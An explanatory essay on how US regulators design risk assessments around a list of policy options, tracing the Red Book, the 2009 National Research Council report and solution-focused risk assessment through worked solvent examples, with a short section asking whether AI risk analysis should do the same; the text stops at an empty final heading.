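# Building risk assessments around policy options, and whether AI risk analysis should do the same

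## Why a committee told regulators to start from the options

Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how large a harm is, and how certain the estimate is. Risk management means choosing what to do about the risk, given the assessment, costs, law and values. US regulators such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) do both. For example, their scientists estimate how many cancers a solvent in drinking water will cause, and their officials decide whether to limit it. Traditionally, officials turned to remedies after they had the estimate. In the National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), a committee told the EPA to list the options for dealing with a problem first, and then design the assessment to help choose among them. The Council is the body through which the US national academies advise the federal government. One of its earlier reports had done much to shape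 the practice that the committee wanted to change.

### The Red Book's four steps

That earlier report is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which people in the field call the Red Book. It split risk assessment into four steps, and the EPA still described its framework in those terms in January 2021.

Suppose that a solvent turns up in a town's wells (the numbers here are invented). In the first step, hazard identification, assessors ask whether the solvent can cause a disease. They look at studies of people exposed to it at work, animal experiments, quick laboratory tests and its chemical similarity to known poisons. In the second step, dose-response assessment, they work out how the chance of disease rises with the dose. Say they conclude that drinking water with one microgram of solvent per litre for a lifetime adds 1 in 100,000 to a person's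 chance of cancer. In the third step, exposure assessment, they find that 20,000 people drink water containing 5 micrograms per litre. In the fourth step, risk characterization, they combine these results. Each resident's extra risk is 5 in 100,000, so the town should expect about one extra cancer over its residents' lifetimes, and the assessors also report how far off that figure could be.

Estimates of cancer risk at low doses could be far off. A standard animal test at the time of the Red Book gave one group of animals the highest dose they could tolerate, a second group half of that, and a third group nothing. Assessors then had to extend a curve from one or two data points down to the far lower doses that people encounter, and several curves fit the same points about equally well. The Red Book's first chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, gives the example of a cancer-causing nitrosamine.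 Three mathematical models put the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million at 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a ninetyfold spread. Bigger experiments could hardly settle which curve was right. The largest animal study then on record used 24,000 animals and aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1 percent, while agencies often worry about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

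So assessors have to make choices that the data do not settle. For example, they must decide whether a benign tumour should count the same as a malignant one, and whether to rely on the most sensitive strain of rat or pool all the strains. The 1983 committee counted 25 such choices in hazard identification and 13 more in dose-response assessment. It called the possible answers "inference options"; regulators now call the answers they use as standard "defaults". Some answers are more cautious than others, meaning they make a substance look more dangerous, and a scientist may pick a cautious one as much to protect the public as because of the evidence.

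### A distinction that people read as a wall

This room for choice explains why the 1983 committee cared so much about keeping assessment and management distinct. Congress had ordered the study after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. It wanted to know, among other things, whether risk assessment should move from the regulatory agencies to a separate institution. The fear was that an agency could manipulate assessments by choosing cautious assumptions for substances it wanted to regulate and lenient ones for substances it preferred to leave alone. The committee thought even the suspicion of this would do damage, because a decision loses legitimacy once people believe someone distorted the science to fit it.

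The National Research Council committee recommended a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two activities. It wanted agencies to write and publish their assessments before deciding, submit them to outside scientists, and follow uniform guidelines that set the defaults in advance, so that nobody could pick assumptions case by case. It rejected a separate institution, partly because its survey of agencies gave no clear evidence that separating the scientists reduced the influence of policy on their work. The two groups also have to talk, because assessors, the committee wrote, "must know what policy options are to be used" to finish their job. For example, they can't calculate how much solvent people will drink after the town installs a filter unless they know about the filter. The Red Book's definition of exposure assessment covers exposure both before and after regulatory controls.

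Practice drifted away from this. In a 1993 volume from the National Academies Press, D. Warner North, who had sat on the Red Book committee, recalled that it had advocated "conceptual distinction, not separation", and argued that one could fairly accuse health agencies of separating risk assessment too far from risk management. Critics of the Red Book pointed out that its warning against inappropriate influences could easily become a ban on any influence from risk managers. By 2009 the National Research Council committee was describing the belief that assessors should not see the decisions their work is meant to inform as a misinterpretation that needed correcting.

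The Red Book left room for the misreading. It was meant to protect the integrity of assessments, and it gave little attention to how an agency should arrange all the parts of a decision. It did say that an agency usually judges first that a chemical presents an appreciable risk and only then begins to develop options for regulating it, though it added that much agency work does not follow that sequence. A reader who took this description for advice would have concluded that options belong at the end.

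### Forerunners

In the 1990s, three expert bodies argued for tying risk assessment more closely to the decisions it informs. In *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a National Research Council committee reviewed how the EPA assessed hazardous air pollutants. The committee kept the four steps of risk assessment but called assessment "a tool, not an end in itself" and advised spending effort on information that helps managers choose among the available actions.

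Two years later another Council committee went further in *Understanding Risk* (1996), arguing that the way an agency words a problem decides, often without anyone noticing, which remedies it will study. One of its examples was California's campaign against the Mediterranean fruit fly, a pest of the state's fruit and vegetable growers. State officials treated the flies as recent arrivals that spraying with the insecticide malathion would wipe out, so most of the analysis concerned residents' exposure to malathion and its effects on them. Some critics held that the flies were already breeding in the state. If they were right, spraying would not eradicate the flies, and biological control, which exposes nobody to malathion, belonged in the comparison. More careful work on malathion doses could not have added that option. The committee therefore asked for explicit attention to problem formulation,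 the step that turns a concern into questions and a plan of analysis, and for the affected parties to take part from the earliest stage.

The third body, a commission set up by the President and Congress, proposed a six-stage cycle in 1997: formulate the problem in a broad context, analyse the risks, define the options, decide, act, and evaluate the results. Options had their own stage, but it still came after the analysis.

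### What the 2009 committee asked for

The EPA commissioned and paid for the 2009 study. It wanted some improvements it could make within two to five years and others for the next ten to twenty. Thomas Burke of Johns Hopkins University chaired the fifteen-member committee. One member, Joseph Rodricks, had also served on the Red Book committee.

The National Research Council committee reported that many risk assessments were taking ten to twenty years. The EPA had been working since the 1980s on trichloroethylene, the most common organic contaminant in groundwater, which researchers have linked to cancer, and did not expect to finish before 2010. It had started on formaldehyde in 1997 and did not expect to finish that before 2010 either. Meanwhile, state and federal agencies kept making decisions without knowing whether those decisions protected anyone's health. The committee listed many causes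 for the delays, including gaps in the data, scientific controversy, political priorities and economic interests. Starting from the options would not remove most of these, but it could help with another problem the committee saw, which is that assessors who do not know what decision their work is for have no natural point at which to stop.

The committee's central recommendation was to treat risk assessment as a method for judging the relative merits of different ways of managing a risk, and to stop treating it as an end in itself. The committee wrote that an assessment that does not help distinguish between those ways is of little use and can even waste resources. It used the term "risk-management option", or "option" for short, for any action that may change the risk, such as a legal standard, a new manufacturing process, a tax, a warning label or a voluntary scheme. In most cases, the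 options considered should include the no-intervention option, which means leaving present rules and practice as they are.

The committee explained the change by comparing the traditional inquiry with the one it proposed. Both start from a signal of harm, such as a cluster of disease or a worrying animal study. Assessors traditionally then ask how probable the harm is and how bad it would be. Under the committee's proposal, they ask what could reduce the hazard or people's exposure to it, and how to use assessment to compare those actions.

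In the town with the solvent in its wells, traditional assessors would report about one extra cancer, and then face years of argument over which curve to fit to the rat data. Their figure is a standalone estimate, not tied to any choice. Under the committee's approach, they would first help list the options: filter the water, switch to another source, advise households to buy bottled water, or do nothing. Then they would estimate the risk under each. An option's benefit is how much it reduces today's risk. If a filter removes four fifths of the solvent, the expected number of cancers falls from 1 to 0.2, a benefit of 0.8 cases.

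This approach raises questions that could be ignored in the first inquiry, such as how well filters work after a few years and whether the other source has a contaminant of its own. The argument about the rats becomes somewhat less important. If risk rises in proportion to dose, the solvent's disputed potency multiplies the benefit of every option by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which option removes the most solvent risk. Potency still matters for deciding whether any option is worth the money.

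The 2009 committee acknowledged that earlier committees had asked for more systematic thinking about options, but said none had moved options to the beginning of the EPA's assessments. It called that move its key procedural change. The 1996 committee had already wanted an explicit step for selecting options, and EPA guidance from 1998 on ecological risk (harm to wildlife and ecosystems) already provided for managers and assessors to discuss management options while planning. Decision analysts had been comparing actions by their consequences since the 1960s, as the 2009 committee also pointed out. The committee added only the requirement that the agency draw up the options as a formal step before anyone planned the assessment.

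The committee kept the four steps and the conceptual distinction between assessment and management. It insisted that managers' preferences must not affect the calculations, though how to ensure this once assessors know the options became a separate dispute. It did not rule out an assessment whose only purpose is to find out whether a problem is big enough to need action.

The procedure it proposed has three phases. In the first (problem formulation and scoping), decision-makers, assessors and affected parties settle what the problem is, which options deserve study and what kinds of analysis would distinguish between them. In the second, assessors plan how detailed the assessment needs to be, carry out the four steps for present conditions and for each option, and check whether the result is good enough to distinguish between the options. If it is not, they return to planning. Other analysts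 work out costs and technical feasibility at the same time. In the third (risk management), officials weigh the benefits of each option against costs, legal requirements and remaining uncertainty, then make and explain their decision. Affected parties have a formal role in all three phases, with time limits so that consultation cannot delay the decision indefinitely.

### The question for AI

Public debate about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence often focuses on one number, the probability of catastrophe, a standalone estimate like the town's one extra cancer. Governments, however, choose between particular rules for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They may, for instance, require outside testing before release, require a licence, or leave current law unchanged. Two people who agree on the probability can disagree about which of these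 rules would lower it, and by how much. AI risk analysts could start from the rules and estimate what each would change, as the committee wanted the EPA to do with its options. But they may have to estimate the size of the danger first, because otherwise they can't tell how drastic the options should be.

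## Stating the problem and listing the options

The National Research Council committee broke the first phase of its procedure, problem formulation and scoping, down into seven questions. For the town with the solvent in its wells, the answers might be as follows (the details are again invented):

1. *What is the problem, and what is its source?* The solvent in the wells probably comes from a former dry-cleaning shop.
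2. *What could anyone do about it, and is the list of options complete?* To filters, another source, bottled water and doing nothing, the town could add digging up the soil under the shop.
3. *Which assessments would show the present risk and how each option would change it?* The town needs an estimate of cancer risk now and under each option, and an engineer's estimate of how well the filters work.
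4. *Which effects matter besides harm to health and ecosystems?* Residents care about their water bills and the taste of the water.
5. *How will the assessments support the decision?* The council will compare the cancers each option prevents with its cost per household.
6. *When must the assessments be ready?* The council sets its budget in six months.
7. *What resources do they need?* The town can pay one consultant, who will use existing well tests.

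The second answer affects much of the later work. If the council considers advising people to buy bottled water, assessors have to find out how many would take the advice and estimate how much solvent people breathe in while showering, because bottled water doesn't prevent that. The committee expected people to go back and forth between the second and third questions, since they may think of more options as they consider what analysts can assess. They may also conclude that they don't need a risk assessment.

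For some routine decisions, the answers already exist. A company seeking approval for a new pesticide knows which toxicity and exposure data the EPA requires, and the committee saw no need to change that.

### From a conversation to a plan of work

EPA guidance already described two kinds of early work, "planning and scoping" and "problem formulation," but the agency used them inconsistently. *The Design of Risk Assessments*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2009 report, explained who takes part in each and what they should produce.

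Planning and scoping begins once a manager decides that a risk assessment is the right tool. It is mainly a discussion between decision-makers and affected parties, with assessors in a supporting role. The group settles why it wants the assessment, which places, people and period the assessment will cover, and which options it will compare. Participants don't have to agree on everything, and the committee thought that waiting for consensus could harm the public. But they should finish with a written statement of the assessment's purpose and what it will include and leave out, along with a budget, a schedule and a record of who does what.

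Problem formulation starts while that discussion is still going on. Decision-makers now talk mainly with assessors, though affected parties with technical knowledge can join in. They choose methods, such as a model for tracking a chemical through the air and a way to express uncertainty. They produce a conceptual model, a diagram with a written explanation that traces the possible harm from its source to the people it reaches. They also produce an analysis plan, which sets out how assessors will get information about each part of the diagram and check that information's quality, who will do the work, and when.

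The committee's example of a planning statement comes from an EPA manual on toxic air pollutants. It concerns a refinery called Acme, whose emissions may be harming people nearby. Assessors will use models to estimate the long-term risk of cancer and other diseases from breathing all of Acme's toxic emissions, for people living within 50 kilometres. They will leave out other routes of exposure.

The statement makes the boundaries of the work clear, but it contains no options. A reader can't tell whether the regulator is thinking of making Acme repair leaking valves, build a taller chimney or close down. It also names no decision-maker and no deadline. The lack of options is odd, because six of the thirteen items on the committee's own checklist for planning and scoping concern remedies. They include ways to cut emissions at the source, ways to reduce people's exposure, and new hazards that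 the remedies might create.

An assessment planned without the options in mind could miss information needed to compare them. To compare valve repairs with a taller chimney, assessors need to know how much pollution comes from the valves and how much from the chimney, and they may not collect this if they are only estimating the refinery's total risk. A taller chimney might also carry pollution beyond the 50-kilometre boundary. If Acme instead washed the pollutants out of its exhaust with water, some would end up in the waste water, and an assessment that covered only inhaled pollution would miss them. That would be a risk-risk tradeoff, in which reducing one risk raises another.

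A more useful statement would start from the decision. It might read, "By June, the state regulator must renew Acme's permit unchanged, require monthly valve repairs, or require equipment that captures vapour from the storage tanks. The assessment will estimate how many people would fall ill under each choice, including those made ill by any pollution that a remedy moves into water or soil."

Assessors can then narrow the work further. The EPA's *Problem Formulation* (2004), a chapter of the same manual, describes a quick way to choose which chemicals to study. Assessors multiply the tons of each chemical that a plant emits in a year by the chemical's cancer potency. They rank the results and work down the list until they have covered, say, 99 percent of the total. In the EPA's example, a plant emits 82 tons of butadiene and less than one ton of beryllium compounds. Beryllium compounds are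 80 times as potent, so butadiene accounts for 24 percent of the total and beryllium for 20 percent. About 18 grams of a highly toxic dioxin account for another 6 percent. The method doesn't account for where the wind blows or where people live. It also can't rank untested chemicals, which the EPA warned may still be important sources of risk.

Drawing the diagram can save a lot of work. The EPA's *Lessons Learned on Planning and Scoping for Environmental Risk Assessments* (2002) describes a case in which agency staff reviewed the conceptual model and found that more than a third of the possible analyses were unnecessary for the question they had agreed on. The case was probably the agency's national assessment of toxic air pollutants. Its planners chose to cover 33 of the 188 pollutants listed in the Clean Air Act, and only exposure through breathing. They left out food and water because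 no suitable national model existed, so a clear question accounts for only part of the narrowing. They also had no list of options, since they wanted the assessment mainly for setting priorities and tracking progress. If this was the case the report describes, the saving came from agreeing on a question, and it doesn't show how much a list of options would add.

The EPA staff warned that planning also takes more work than people assume. One of their examples was the Cumulative Risk Initiative, a project on air pollution in and around Chicago that grew out of citizens' petitions. The participants discussed noise, smells and indoor air, but later dropped all three. They also decided to use only existing data and not to estimate anyone's exposure. After several years, the project was producing a report that did not estimate risk. The staff thought the narrowing had probably helped, because citizens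 and managers might otherwise have stopped supporting the project before it finished. They blamed "too many cooks in the kitchen" for some of the delays and mistakes. Relations with the petitioners stayed good, though, and the staff suggested that the more influence people feel they have, the more patient they are.

### What belongs on the list

Analysts can't identify the best option by comparison if it isn't on the list. The list should usually include the no-intervention option, and the National Research Council committee wanted analysts to estimate the costs of that option too. Conditions can change even if the rules stay the same. The solvent may spread to more wells, for example, or a region's demand for electricity may outgrow its supply.

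The committee also wanted options that regulators might not think of as regulation, such as saving energy, switching to safer materials, forming partnerships with companies and informing the public. Even so, some lists will be short. For contaminated mud on a riverbed, the choice may be between removing it, covering it and letting it recover naturally. Where no practical treatment exists for polluted soil, the options may differ only in how much of it to dig out.

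The committee suggested looking for new options by asking what function the polluting activity serves. It borrowed this idea from life-cycle assessment, the study of a product's effects from raw materials to disposal. Analysts in that field compare alternatives by how well they deliver the same useful result, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Suppose one power plant emits 10 kilograms of soot an hour while generating 100,000 kilowatt-hours, and another emits 6 kilograms while generating 40,000. The second plant emits less soot per hour but more per kilowatt-hour, at 0.15 grams compared with 0.10 for the first. Once analysts count in kilowatt-hours, they can also compare both plants with a wind farm, or with insulation that makes some of the electricity unnecessary.

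The National Research Council committee gave the example of a company that wants to build a power plant in a low-income neighbourhood that already has power plants or similar sources of pollution. The new plant would run only when demand is high. In a conventional assessment, the company checks whether the plant would break an air-quality standard, or whether its toxic emissions would give the most exposed person more than a one-in-a-million risk. It discusses other sites in a separate part of the analysis and doesn't formally compare other technologies. Residents who distrust the result have to argue about its details, such as whether the company used the right model of how smoke spreads, or where the most exposed person would live. Even if they win, that may have no bearing on which option is best.

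Under the committee's approach, the regulator first asks what the plant is for, which might be to close an expected gap between electricity supply and demand at peak times. The region could also close that gap by using electricity more efficiently, storing it, running existing plants more, or building a plant elsewhere or with a different fuel. The regulator, the company and residents then agree on what to measure for each option, including doing nothing. The committee suggested the cost per kilowatt-hour, the total health risk, how that risk falls on different groups, and the chance of blackouts. A high chance of blackouts would support the company's case that the region needs new capacity. People who live near the alternative sites take part from the start, which makes it harder to move the plant to a community that nobody has consulted.

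The committee expected people to object that this would take time. It replied that the early effort should reduce arguments later and let one plan cover several projects with the same aim. It also admitted that the analysis might still favour building the plant in the low-income neighbourhood, and that residents would then be unhappy however fair the process had been. The committee called its examples stylized, and perhaps caricatures of existing practice, so they explain the method but are not evidence that it saves time or reduces conflict.

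Its drinking-water example shows that asking about the function can also change who the assessment is for. Assessors have mostly helped the EPA set separate limits for separate contaminants. But the quality of drinking water depends on decisions about sewage treatment, protecting rivers and reservoirs, water treatment, pipes, staff training and emergency response, and the owners and operators of water systems make many of these decisions. They face tradeoffs that separate limits can hide. For example, disinfectants kill microbes but can leave toxic by-products in the water. Using less disinfectant reduces the risk from by-products but may expose people with weakened immune systems to dangerous infections.

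In this example, the function is to provide drinking water with the lowest overall risk that the system can achieve within its budget. The law would still require the EPA to set limits, but the committee wanted the agency to turn more of its risk assessment into tools for local operators. With these tools, an operator could compare how options such as a new treatment plant or better protection of the river would affect microbes and chemicals together.

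### Real solutions and "trying out numbers"

In 2011 Adam Finkel, who had served on the committee, proposed a version of the approach that he called solution-focused risk assessment. He wanted analysts to ask first how good the available solutions are, rather than how bad the problem is. He feared that the longer analysts study a risk on its own, the more likely they are to define the problem in a way that excludes some solutions.

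*Channeling Synthetic Biology Through "Solution-Focused Risk Assessment"* (Finkel, 2014) uses plastic water bottles to contrast two ways of stating a problem. A traditional assessor might ask how much of each of five chemicals to allow in the plastic. Finkel would ask how to give people easy access to cold drinking water, perhaps with 29 billion fewer bottles bought and thrown away each year. Public drinking fountains would be an option only if the problem were stated the second way.

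In the same talk he applied the method to mosquitoes engineered to carry a lethal gene. Releasing them might briefly increase the spread of disease or harm animals that eat mosquitoes. An assessor who looked only at the mosquitoes would have to judge whether these risks were acceptable in themselves. Finkel first stated the goal of reducing illness and death from dengue fever, then listed other ways to achieve it. Pesticides can damage ecosystems and people's health, bed nets and repellents work less well, changing the mosquitoes' habitat is expensive, and no vaccine was available in 2014. The engineered mosquitoes might therefore be a good choice even if they posed some risk.

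How broadly to define the function is a matter of judgment. Defining it as "cold drinking water" rather than "safe plastic bottles" adds fountains to the options, but a very broad definition produces options that the regulator has no power to adopt and nobody has time to assess. The committee wanted to broaden the list only "within reason" and thought the participants and their deadlines would determine how far to go.

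Finkel also objected to agencies' frequent practice of proposing a limit and then assessing a few stricter or looser ones, which looks like comparing options. When the EPA reviewed its rules on fine particles in 2006, for instance, it considered the existing situation, an annual average limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and a stricter limit of 14, which it rejected. Finkel called this "trying out numbers". A limit of 14 is a goal, and the agency hadn't specified what anyone would do to reach it. A real option would be an action, such as fitting filters to diesel engines, with costs, benefits and side effects that analysts can estimate. The best set of such measures might bring the average down to 14 micrograms, or to 11, but the agency wouldn't find that out by comparing limits of 14 and 15.

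The EPA's air office described a difficulty that supports his point. It told the National Research Council committee that its staff compare possible standards by simulating air that only just meets each one. A city can meet a daily pollution limit by cleaning up its few worst days or by reducing pollution all year. If no level of the pollutant is safe, reducing pollution all year prevents more illness. The office said that for such pollutants, the way its staff simulate compliance can greatly affect the estimated risk. So the benefit of a standard depends partly on how people meet it.

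### When nobody knows how big the problem is

The main objection to starting from options is that people may not know whether a problem deserves action until they know its size. An official who has just read a worrying animal study of a chemical can't tell whether the chemical will harm one person or a million. If it will harm only one, the time spent drawing up options and comparing their effects may be wasted. There may also be nothing anyone can do about the problem.

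The National Research Council committee accepted that this objection had "some legitimacy". It replied that agencies could still assess a problem's size alone, and assumed they would sometimes make quick screening estimates to spot or dismiss problems. It wanted analysts to consider both the problem and the possible remedies, and thought the EPA had spent too much effort on the problem.

A screening estimate doesn't have to be accurate, so it can take little work. Suppose the town's assessors use the most cautious dose-response curve and assume everyone drinks from the worst well for a lifetime. If the extra risk still comes to only 1 in 10 million, the town's 20,000 residents should expect at most 0.002 extra cancers, and the council can turn to other matters. If it comes to 5 in 100,000, or one extra cancer, the council has learned less, because the cautious assumptions may have inflated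 the figure, but it has a reason to start listing options. The EPA's air office told the National Research Council committee that it uses early estimates in much this way. They generally support decisions either not to regulate or to look more closely at a few pollutants, and the office usually does a more refined assessment before it orders expensive controls.

Screening only works if assessors can find an assumption that is clearly too cautious and still gives a low number. Where they can't, the objection still partly holds. Even Finkel's method requires a rough estimate of the size of the problem. He tentatively concluded, for example, that an engineered organism is more attractive when the risk of leaving things as they are is large, so someone has to estimate that risk.

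However, people also need to think about options when they decide how big a problem has to be to pass screening. The council might reasonably pay for a cheap repair to prevent a risk that is far too small to justify a new treatment plant. A rough list of remedies and their likely costs therefore helps to set the screening threshold. People can start the list and the first estimate together, and the estimate can be rough too.

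In its chapter on design, the National Research Council committee also conceded that some complex problems may be best handled by completing a thorough assessment of the health risks and the most vulnerable groups before considering how to control the risks. Its example was the Clean Air Act, under which this approach had reduced air pollution over four decades. The example is awkward for Finkel because his complaint about trying out numbers concerned limits set under the same Act.

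Starting from the risk has worked for common air pollutants, likely for two reasons. Researchers have studied these pollutants heavily, including their effects on people at everyday levels, so the EPA can estimate the harm fairly well before anyone discusses remedies. The pollutants also come from so many sources that no national list could include every useful measure. The EPA sets a national limit and leaves much of the choice of measures to the states, whose officials can later compare options for their own cities.

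## Estimating what each option would change

Once the options are listed, assessors work through the Red Book's four steps for each one as well as for present conditions. Most of the extra work is in the exposure step. Suppose the town with the solvent in its wells is considering filters. An engineer estimates how much solvent the filters would remove and how certain that figure is. The assessors then work out how much solvent each group of residents would still take in. They usually need to identify the hazards only once, unless an option brings in a new substance. One dose-response curve can often be used for every option, as long as it covers the lower doses the options would produce. In the last step, the assessors report how each option would raise or lower the risk, who would benefit, and how confident they are.

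An option's benefit, as the National Research Council committee defined it, also takes account of any new harm the option causes. For a health risk, this means:

benefit = risk with no intervention − risk that remains − new risk that the option creates

A standalone estimate gives only the first term. That term equals the benefit of an option that would eliminate the problem without side effects, and few lists of options include one. The first term is also a forecast, so it may differ from today's risk.

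### A solvent and its substitute

Perchloroethylene is a dry-cleaning solvent that damages the nervous system and probably causes cancer. In a December 2024 rule, the EPA (2024) ordered dry cleaners to stop using it within ten years. About 6,000 cleaners still used it. The benefit of the phaseout is smaller than the present harm from those businesses, because the machines are old and cleaners have bought very few new ones in recent years. The EPA expected only about 60 machines to be running at the end of the ten years. If cleaners would have retired most of the machines anyway, the benefit comes mainly from making them do it sooner.

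The last term in the formula depends on what cleaners use instead. One possibility is 1-bromopropane (n-propyl bromide). EPA's *Risk Management for 1-Bromopropane (1-BP)* lists cancer, reduced fertility and damage to the liver, kidneys and nervous system among the chemical's effects. In 2008 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported nerve damage from its use as a replacement for perchloroethylene in dry cleaning.

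Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 dry cleaners use perchloroethylene and together cause 10 illnesses a year. Banning it would prevent all 10. But suppose a cleaner using n-propyl bromide causes twice as many illnesses, or 0.2 a year. If 20 cleaners switch to it and the other 80 switch to harmless methods, they cause 4 new illnesses, and the benefit of the ban falls to 6. If 50 switch to it, the benefit is zero, and if more than 50 do, the ban causes more illnesses than it prevents. Assessors who studied only perchloroethylene could estimate the 10 illnesses precisely and still not know whether the ban would help.

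The EPA has regulated the two solvents separately. In July 2024 it proposed banning n-propyl bromide in dry cleaning, but it had not issued a final rule by mid-2026, according to the US law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*. The perchloroethylene rule forbids using that solvent in machines acquired after the rule's first six months. So a dry cleaner replacing a machine could be barred from using perchloroethylene in the new one while the ban on n-propyl bromide was still only a proposal.

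Regulators could also let some cleaners keep using perchloroethylene but require better protection for workers. This would leave some of the old risk but give cleaners less reason to switch to something worse. The EPA may consider this for large industrial operations. Bergeson, Engler and colleagues (2026) report in *EPA Extends Certain Compliance Dates for PCE and CTC Risk Management Rules* that the agency is reconsidering its rule and has asked for information on workplace controls in industrial dry cleaning and on how well the alternatives perform there.

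A comparison like this is only fair if assessors treat uncertainty the same way for every option, as the National Research Council committee recommended. If they use a cautious, high estimate for a well-studied solvent and enter zero for an untested substitute, a ban will look better than it is. They can also mislead by counting only the harms they can price. The EPA valued the benefits of its whole perchloroethylene rule at $32.6 million to $84.6 million a year. That estimate includes reductions in four kinds of cancer but leaves out nerve damage, which the agency could not express in money. A comparison with n-propyl bromide on the same basis would leave out the harm doctors have already seen in dry cleaning.

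Companies can also exaggerate a tradeoff to discourage regulation. In slides posted by the ASU College of Law (2014), Finkel mocked companies that used another solvent, methylene chloride, for warning that they would switch to something flammable if regulators restricted it. He counted 46 US accidents between 1990 and 2004 involving acetone, which is flammable. None occurred in the kinds of work that used methylene chloride, and the overall accident rate fell after a 1997 rule restricted methylene chloride. Manufacturers promoted n-propyl bromide as a substitute after that rule, so the real tradeoff involved poisoning rather than fire. Assessors therefore need evidence of what people would switch to, just as they need evidence of how well a filter works.

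### A choice between three options

In this invented case, all amounts are in millions of dollars. An industrial solvent causes tumours in rats, and toxicologists have two theories about why. If the tumours come from a process that also occurs in people, the solvent will cause 1,000 in harm, based on an agreed money value for each illness. If the process occurs only in rats, the solvent will cause no harm. The probability that it harms people, *p*, is 0.3.

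The regulator has three options. Option A is to do nothing. Option B, banning the solvent, costs 400 and removes 95 percent of any harm. Option C, banning it only where workers are most exposed, costs 100 and removes 40 percent.

| Option | Cost | Net benefit if the solvent is harmful | Net benefit if it is harmless | Expected net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: no intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
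| B: full ban | 400 | 950 − 400 = 550 | −400 | −115 |
| C: partial ban | 100 | 400 − 100 = 300 | −100 | 20 |

The last column shows each option's expected net benefit, which is the sum of its two outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For the partial ban, that is 0.3 × 300 + 0.7 × (−100) = 20. This is the highest of any option, because the partial ban does fairly well if the solvent is harmful and loses little if it is harmless. The regulator would do better with a full ban if it knew the solvent was harmful, and with no action if it knew the solvent was harmless.

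The partial ban's lead over doing nothing is small, so a new risk could easily reverse the result. If the replacement solvent caused harm of 30 whichever theory was right, the ban's expected net benefit would fall to −10, and the regulator would do better to leave the rules unchanged.

### Finding the switching points

The figure of 0.3 is a judgment, and another toxicologist might choose 0.2 or 0.5. Analysts can deal with this by finding the switching points, the values of *p* at which the best option changes. They start by writing each option's expected net benefit in terms of *p*:

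- A: 0
- B: 950*p* − 400
- C: 400*p* − 100

The partial ban is better than no intervention when 400*p* − 100 > 0, or *p* > 0.25. The full ban is better than the partial ban when 950*p* − 400 > 400*p* − 100, which simplifies to 550*p* > 300, so *p* must be above about 0.545. The full ban becomes better than no intervention at about *p* = 0.42, but this doesn't affect the choice because the partial ban is better than both there.

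The regulator should therefore do nothing if *p* is below 0.25, choose the partial ban if it is between 0.25 and 0.545, and choose the full ban if it is higher. Two toxicologists who put *p* at 0.3 and 0.5 don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both would choose the partial ban. If they put it at 0.2 and 0.3, one would do nothing and the other would choose the partial ban, even though their estimates are closer. Further research on the solvent can improve the choice only if it might move *p* past one of these switching points. Analysts comparing rules for AI can look for switching points in the same way.

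Switching points also make it easier to use conflicting expert opinions. When the EPA analysed a standard for fine particles, it asked experts how strongly the particles affect death rates, then calculated a separate risk estimate from each expert's answer. The National Research Council committee doubted that officials could use these results well, because the results didn't show which values were more likely. With switching points as well, officials could at least see which option each expert's answer supported.

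The same method works for the other numbers in the case. With *p* fixed at 0.3, the expected harm is 300, so a partial ban that costs 100 is worthwhile only if it removes more than a third of the harm. The estimate of 40 percent is not far above that, so the regulator should investigate how much harm the partial ban would remove, as well as whether the solvent causes cancer. Making the full ban more effective would not justify it, because even if it removed all the harm, it would prevent an expected 300 at a cost of 400.

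### When an average gives the wrong answer

In the solvent case, a 30 percent chance of 1,000 and a 70 percent chance of zero average out to 300, a number neither theory predicts. The National Research Council committee called averaging incompatible models a fundamental mathematical error. It warned against calling such a figure the "best estimate", because officials may then regulate as if the harm were exactly 300. The committee argued that assessors are less likely to average incompatible models if they have to say which option each theory supports.

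In the solvent case, however, using the average harm gives the right answer. If the harm were exactly 300, the full ban would remove 285 and have a net benefit of −115, and the partial ban would remove 120 and have a net benefit of 20, the same results as before. Each option removes a fixed percentage of the harm, so its benefit is proportional to the harm, and it doesn't matter whether analysts average the harm first or calculate the benefits first.

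The average fails if the benefits are not proportional to the harm. Suppose option C is now an early treatment programme with a limited number of places. It still costs 100, but it removes all the harm up to a maximum of 150. If the regulator assumes that the harm is 300, the programme fills all its places and removes 150, for a net benefit of 50, and appears to be the best option.

There is a 70 percent chance that the solvent is harmless, in which case the programme has nobody to treat and loses its full cost of 100. There is a 30 percent chance that the solvent does 1,000 of harm, of which the programme can remove only 150, for a net benefit of 50. The programme's expected net benefit is therefore 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × (−100) = −55. Doing nothing is the best option when *p*, the probability that the solvent is harmful, is below about 0.42, and the full ban is best above that. The regulator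 should therefore choose no intervention at *p* = 0.3, and the treatment programme is not the best option at any value of *p*.

An average can also make a good option look bad. Suppose the regulator could pay 100 for emergency hospital capacity that removes only harm beyond the first 500. If the harm were exactly 300, the capacity would go unused and the regulator would lose 100. But if 300 is the average because there is a 30 percent chance of 1,000 in harm, the capacity removes an expected 150, for a net benefit of 50. Averages are especially misleading for measures that help only when things go very badly.

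The committee distinguished between two similarly named methods that differ in the order of calculation. In "expected-value decision-making", analysts work out how each option would perform under each theory and then average the results, which gives −55 for the treatment programme. In "decision-making by expected value", they average the theories first and then look for the option that best suits the average, which gives 50. The committee called the first method "coherent although ethically controversial" and the second "incorrect and precarious".

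The committee suggested that assessors instead state the probability of each theory and the option that would be best if it were true. For the original solvent case, they would report a 30 percent chance that the solvent is harmful and a full ban is best, and a 70 percent chance that it is harmless and no intervention is best. This is clearer than an average of 300, but it leaves out the partial ban, which has the highest expected net benefit. Officials have to choose before they know which theory is right, so they need to see how every option would perform under both.

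They may also have good reasons not to choose the option with the highest expected net benefit. If the solvent is harmful, the partial ban would leave 600 of harm and the full ban would leave 50. Some officials might accept a worse average result to avoid the larger loss, especially if it would fall on people who gained nothing from the solvent. The National Academies' *Approaches to Accounting for Uncertainty*, an appendix to a 2013 report, warns that basing decisions on extreme outcomes usually wastes scarce resources. Analysts can show how much expected net benefit officials would give up for the extra protection, but they can't settle whether it is worth it.

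### How uncertain is the comparison?

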